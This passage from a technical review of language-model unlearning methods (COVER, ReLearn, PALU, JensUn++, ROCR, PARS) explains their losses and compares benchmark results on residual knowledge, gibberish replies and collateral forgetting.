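Their method, COVER, estimates this from harmless text before any unlearning. It compares the model's activations for the same sentence in two languages, s and t. The margin M(s, t) is the similarity between a sentence and its translation, minus the similarity between that sentence and the closest sentence in t with a different meaning. A large margin suggests that the model represents the two languages in a shared way. The simplest version scores a set S of languages by

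coverage(S) = average, over languages t outside S, of the largest M(s, t) for any s in S

and chooses the set with the highest score. The full version also uses features such as the worst-covered language, and learns how to weight them from 180 earlier unlearning results.

Skow and colleagues tested COVER on sets of six languages, unlearning in three with SimNPO and measuring residual access in the other three. In a set that included Hausa, Nepali and Swahili, the three languages COVER chose left 7.8 to 27.3 per cent less residual access than the average choice of three. The gain was largest for Tiny Aya and smallest for one of the two removal requests with Llama. That smallest gain, 3.8 points, was less than its variation between training orders, and reusing the best languages from an earlier request would have gained 11.3 points.

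Picking the three languages that work best individually is a poor substitute. In a different set of six languages, Llama gave the full fact in 32 per cent of its answers after unlearning in its three best individual languages, compared with 26 per cent for COVER and 29 per cent for three randomly chosen comparison sets. Unlearning in each of the best individual languages may carry over to the same other languages, leaving the rest uncovered.

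Even with COVER, 27 to 45 per cent of the original access remained in the three languages without unlearning examples. The improvement was also smaller on real news articles with human translations. Residual access fell by 6.1 per cent in Aya and 2.6 per cent in Qwen for prompts from the beginning of an article, and by 2.0 and 0.9 per cent for prompts from the middle. Aya's text on articles it should have kept also became less accurate.

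### Vague answers in place of the fact

Better examples don't settle what the model should say instead. The loss in gradient ascent and NPO only makes an answer less likely, so the model often ends up producing gibberish. ReLearn, by Xu and colleagues, supplies a new answer and trains the model on it in the ordinary way.

A language model first rewrites each question in the forget set. It changes the phrasing, adds a situation or some noise, or approaches the fact differently, for instance by asking for the parts of an email address instead of the whole address. It then writes a relevant but vague answer to each version, for example saying that fans can reach a person through conventional electronic channels. A check rejects answers that introduce new private details. Xu and colleagues also turn the answers into sentences to complete, so that the model being trained doesn't learn the new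 behaviour only for questions. They also mix in general questions and the retain set.

On the private details in KnowUnDo, Llama-2-7B trained with ReLearn forgot 88 per cent of the facts it should forget and kept 74 per cent of the others. With NPO and a retain term, it forgot 99 per cent but kept only 45. On TOFU, the corresponding figures were 81 and 98 per cent for ReLearn, and 100 and 54 per cent for NPO. A reply counts as forgotten if it contains few of the answer's key terms or contradicts the answer. Gibberish therefore counts as complete forgetting, which makes NPO look better than it is. Human raters gave ReLearn's replies 4.7 out of 5 for relevance and NPO's 1.2.

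When Xu and colleagues also tested storing the model's parameters less precisely, the forgetting rate fell by 18 per cent for NPO and 10 per cent for gradient ascent, but rose slightly for ReLearn. For KnowUnDo, writing the data and training the model took four hours, with 1.15 million tokens of input to the language model and 310,000 of output.

### Making the plausible answers equally likely

A developer can also aim for uncertainty instead of a particular reply. Entropy, −Σ p · log p, is highest when all the options are equally likely. PDU maximises it over the whole vocabulary. Zhai and colleagues restrict it to the K most likely tokens, using the loss

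loss = (1/K) · sum of (z_i − c)² over the K tokens that the original model found most likely

where z_i is the logit of token i and c is a common target value. Suppose the logits for the first tokens of "Tartu", "Riga" and "Vilnius" are 8, 5 and 4. Moving all three to c makes the three cities equally likely, and a low c also makes them less likely compared with other tokens. In the experiments, K was 5,000 and c was the average of all the model's logits.

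Their method, PALU, applies this loss only to the first three tokens of each sensitive phrase. A separate term keeps the model's predictions on the harmless tokens unchanged. PALU therefore avoids the imbalance that Yoon and colleagues found, in which unlearning suppresses the template but leaves the name. It does not train on the later tokens of a sensitive phrase, so a user who typed the beginning of a long name might still get the rest.

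On TOFU, PALU made Llama-3.1-8B forget 5 per cent of the authors with a forget quality of 0.92, compared with 0.63 for NPO. A score of 1 means no detectable difference from the retrained model. With PALU, model utility was 0.616, close to the retrained model's 0.632. But TOFU's test reuses the training questions. Peleg and colleagues tested PDU with harder questions. After they used it to remove all four SUITE topics from Llama-3.2-3B, 33 per cent of the facts were still revealed by at least one query.

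### Training a model to refuse

JensUn replaces the answer with a fixed refusal, as refusal tuning does, but uses a different loss. Singh and colleagues measure the gap between the model's predictions P and the target Q with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P, M) + ½ · KL(Q, M), where M = ½ · (P + Q)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The same measure keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to those of the original model.

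The advantage shows at the start of training. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the next token of the refusal. The sizes of the gradients on the logits are

ordinary loss: 2(1 − q)
JensUn: q(1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q)

If q is 0.001, these are 1.998 and 0.007. At the start of training, the retain loss has no gradient because the model still matches the original, so nothing opposes the large steps of the ordinary loss. Singh and colleagues found that these early steps damaged the model and that further training didn't repair it. JensUn's early steps are small, and the retain loss begins to act as soon as the model changes.

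However, JensUn's models often begin the refusal but then continue with other text. Asked about Britney Spears's crisis of 2007, one began with "No" and continued with the singer of the band No Doubt. Peleg and colleagues developed JensUn++ to fix this, taking the new refusal from the original model's replies to questions about things that don't exist, such as "I am unable to verify this information."

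They also train the model to refuse partway through an answer. The training text might contain "Ilse Marant was born in" followed by the refusal, with the answer cut off at a random point. This addresses the weakness that Yoon and colleagues exposed by typing the opening of an answer. JensUn++ also rescales the forget loss during training to keep its gradient about as large as the retain loss's.

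The table shows the results after Peleg and colleagues removed SUITE's four topics from Llama-3.2-3B one after another. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Facts revealed by any query | Gibberish replies | Retain questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95 | 0 | 53 |
| Gradient difference | 38 | 84 | 47 |
| PDU | 33 | 80 | 52 |
| NPO | 29 | 25 | 43 |
| JensUn | 14 | 77 | 50 |
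| JensUn++ | 3 | 0 | 52 |

With Ministral-3-3B, JensUn++ also left 3 per cent of the facts, and accuracy on retain questions fell from 53 to 50 per cent. These are the strongest results so far on questions not used in training. However, Peleg and colleagues chose every method's settings on one of the four topics. JensUn++ also did worst on the topic it removed last, where 12 per cent of Llama's facts still leaked.

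### Redirecting one concept to another

All the methods so far train on questions or texts. Ye and colleagues argue that the possible questions are endless but the concept behind them stays the same, so they change the concept. Their method, Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), makes a model treat one person as another, for example by processing the name Stephen King as if it were Donald Trump.

In each layer of the network, a matrix W turns a list of activations k into an output, which the layer adds to its hidden state. Ye and colleagues run five sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model and average the activations at the last token of the name. This gives k. They record the average hidden state for King, h_f, and for Trump, h_t. The edit should add the difference R = h_t − h_f whenever k occurs and leave all other outputs unchanged. Their solution simplifies to

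new W = W + R · (kᵀP) / (1 + kᵀPk)

The added matrix is a column, R, multiplied by a row, kᵀP. It is "rank one" because all its rows are multiples of one another. The matrix P removes the directions used by ordinary text. Ye and colleagues estimate these directions once per model from 100,000 Wikipedia entries.

Suppose k is (3, 1) and ordinary text uses only the second position. P sets that position to zero, so kᵀP is (3, 0) and kᵀPk is 9. The added matrix is R · (3, 0)/10. Multiplying it by k gives 0.9R, so the name moves nine-tenths of the way from King to Trump. Multiplying it by (0, 1) gives zero, so ordinary text is unaffected.

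One edit took 21 seconds, whereas DPO took up to 40 minutes. The table shows the percentage by which ROCR reduced the probability of the correct answer on the ORT benchmark. The figures in brackets show the reduction on questions the model should still answer.

| Model | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Character by character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 71 (3) | 60 (8) | 25 (3) | 29 (2) |
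| Mistral-7B | 59 (7) | 45 (6) | 19 (2) | 22 (−3) |

On Llama, ROCR beat gradient ascent, NPO, refusal tuning and DPO in every test format and did less damage in nearly all of them. The format still matters a lot. On multiple choice, after adjusting for guessing, ROCR lowered Llama's score 38 per cent of the way to chance, only slightly further than gradient ascent's 31 per cent.

The edit also depends on the person's name appearing in the prompt. "Which author wrote *Carrie*?" does not contain "Stephen King", so the activations that trigger the redirection may never occur. The same could happen with a pen name or a name written in another script. ROCR also redirects everything about a person, so it can't remove Marant's birthplace while keeping facts about her symphonies.

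### Training against probes

PARS, by Reisizadeh and colleagues, addresses the hidden layers, where their probes had recovered answers that the model no longer gave. It sets two training processes against each other. Let θ be the model's parameters and φ those of several probes, each of which tries to reproduce forget-set text from one layer's activations. The objective is

minimise over θ, maximise over φ: L_forget + α · L_retain − β · L_probe(θ, φ)

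L_forget is the NPO loss, L_retain is the ordinary loss on the retain set, and L_probe is the average loss of the probes. Because L_probe has a minus sign, maximising the expression over φ makes the probes as accurate as possible. Minimising it over θ then changes the model so that even these probes do badly. Without the maximisation over φ, training could make a weak probe fail by slightly changing the form in which the model stores the information.

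On MUSE's news articles, PARS made forgetting harder to reverse. After 75 steps of training on a small part of the forget set, the score for reciting the articles rose to 26.8 out of 100 with PARS, compared with 41.5 for NPO and 41.3 for SAM, a version of NPO designed to resist such training. On questions about the articles, PARS scored 45.3 and the other two each scored 50.1. The paper reports improvements over SAM of 61 and 19 per cent, but the scores in its table work out to 35 and 10 per cent.

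PARS was less effective on TOFU. Llama-3.2-1B answered 13.0 per cent of questions correctly after PARS and 18.6 per cent after NPO, but further training raised both figures to 20.4. When 64 answers were sampled per question, at least one was correct for 73.7 per cent of the questions after PARS, hardly better than the 75.9 per cent after NPO. Most of the news knowledge also remained after PARS, with a score of 40.1 on questions before any further training, compared with 63.7 for the original model. Making a fact hard to read from the hidden layers evidently doesn't guarantee that the model stops stating it.

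### When forgetting spreads too far

A method that forgets more wordings of a fact can also forget more of everything else. Peleg and colleagues describe this as an asymmetric generalisation problem, because forgetting has to extend to every way of asking for a few facts, while retention concerns every other fact the model knows. A hundred paraphrases cover a good part of the ways to ask where Marant was born, but a hundred retain questions cover almost nothing of what the model should keep.

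The retain set therefore helps determine what the model forgets. In the reduced version of SUITE, the word "Challenger" appears only in questions about the disaster, so a model can lower its forget loss by reacting to the word, and no retain question penalises this. Peleg and colleagues asked models trained this way which letter in "Challenger" is the first to appear a second time. Only the JensUn++ model gave the correct answer, L. The NPO model output C, the gradient difference model output S, and the RMU model repeated the word "Answer".

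They tested such damage systematically with questions that resemble the forget set in different respects:

- Same word: how deep is the Challenger Deep, a trench in the Pacific?
- Same pattern: how many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100 metres?
- Same subject: in what year did the shuttle Challenger first fly?

Further questions cover subjects increasingly distant from the disaster, in 15 steps from the shuttle Columbia to other space missions and accidents. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly after training on the reduced version.

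| Method | Same word | Same pattern | Same subject | Steps 1–5 | Steps 6–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 70 | 36 | 44 | 36 | 48 |
| Gradient difference | 42 | 6 | 0 | 14 | 19 |
| NPO | 58 | 26 | 16 | 21 | 38 |
| PDU | 64 | 20 | 12 | 24 | 34 |
| RMU | 56 | 34 | 0 | 38 | 45 |
| JensUn | 64 | 24 | 0 | 36 | 43 |
| JensUn++ | 70 | 36 | 0 | 32 | 43 |

Only gradient difference greatly reduced general knowledge, so a broad test of academic subjects would have missed most of this damage. The worst losses were on other facts about the shuttle itself, where even JensUn++ fell to zero. Gradient difference, NPO and PDU, which train on correct answers to the questions in the retain set, also did worse on distant subjects than the methods that keep the model close to its original predictions or activations.

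SUITE's training set includes half of its word, pattern and subject questions, and training on them repairs much of the damage. After JensUn++ removed all four topics using the full training data, Llama answered 39 per cent of the same-subject questions, compared with 44 before unlearning. Ministral answered 29 per cent, down from 39. Accuracy on steps 11 to 15, which the training data leaves out, fell by only 3 points in Llama and 6 in Ministral. Models can therefore retain knowledge of subjects without training examples, but the facts nearest the target remain the hardest to keep.

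### Closeness to an ideal model

The methods also differ in how closely the edited model's answers match those of a model that never had the fact. Redirection does worst here. One edited model said that King's first novel was *The Art of the Deal*, and another answer said that King's family settled in Queens when he was 11. If a developer redirected Marant to Jean Sibelius, the model would probably say she was born in Hämeenlinna, where Sibelius was born. It would no longer name Tartu, but an ideal model would almost never name Hämeenlinna, so the distance between the two models' answers would be close to 1. Ye and colleagues tried redirecting to random noise, which led to slightly less forgetting, and to a refusal, which gave results that varied more between formats.

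A refusal is truthful but can reveal that the developer removed something. JensUn++ reduces this problem by wording refusals the way the model already admits ignorance. An ideal model might well give a similar answer about an obscure composer, but it would more often guess about a famous person, so a model that declines every question about one episode in Britney Spears's life makes the deletion easy to notice. ReLearn's vague replies can also reveal the deletion, since few models without the fact would be so consistently evasive.

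PALU's target also differs from real ignorance. It spreads probability evenly over thousands of tokens, whereas a model that had never read about Marant would still favour cities over other words, and Baltic cities over most others. Zhai and colleagues measured how familiar the forget set is to a model compared with text it never saw, with 0.5 meaning equally familiar. The retrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.36 and PALU's model scored 0.14. The researchers acknowledge that PALU prioritises strong suppression over matching the retrained model.

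PARS does not match the retrained model from the Leak@k experiments. It gives 13.0 per cent correct answers, below the retrained model's 16.9 per cent, but it reaches 73.7 per cent over 64 samples, above the 62 per cent that the retrained model reached over 128.

Syntactic diversification, SUITE's training data and COVER only select examples, so the distance from an ideal model depends largely on the loss that a developer combines them with. The methods also faced very different tests:

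| Method | Wordings in the tests | New to the method? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic diversification | The original questions about authors' names | Yes, but all in one pattern |
| JensUn++ with SUITE | Paraphrases by another language model, indirect questions, French, Spanish, role-play | Yes |
| COVER | Languages without unlearning examples | Yes |
| ReLearn | Original TOFU questions and a separate set from KnowUnDo | Yes, though it trained on variants of the questions |
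| ROCR | Four question formats | Yes, since it trains on no questions |
| PALU | TOFU's training questions, and questions about news articles | Only the news questions |
| PARS | TOFU's training questions, and questions about news articles | Only the news questions |
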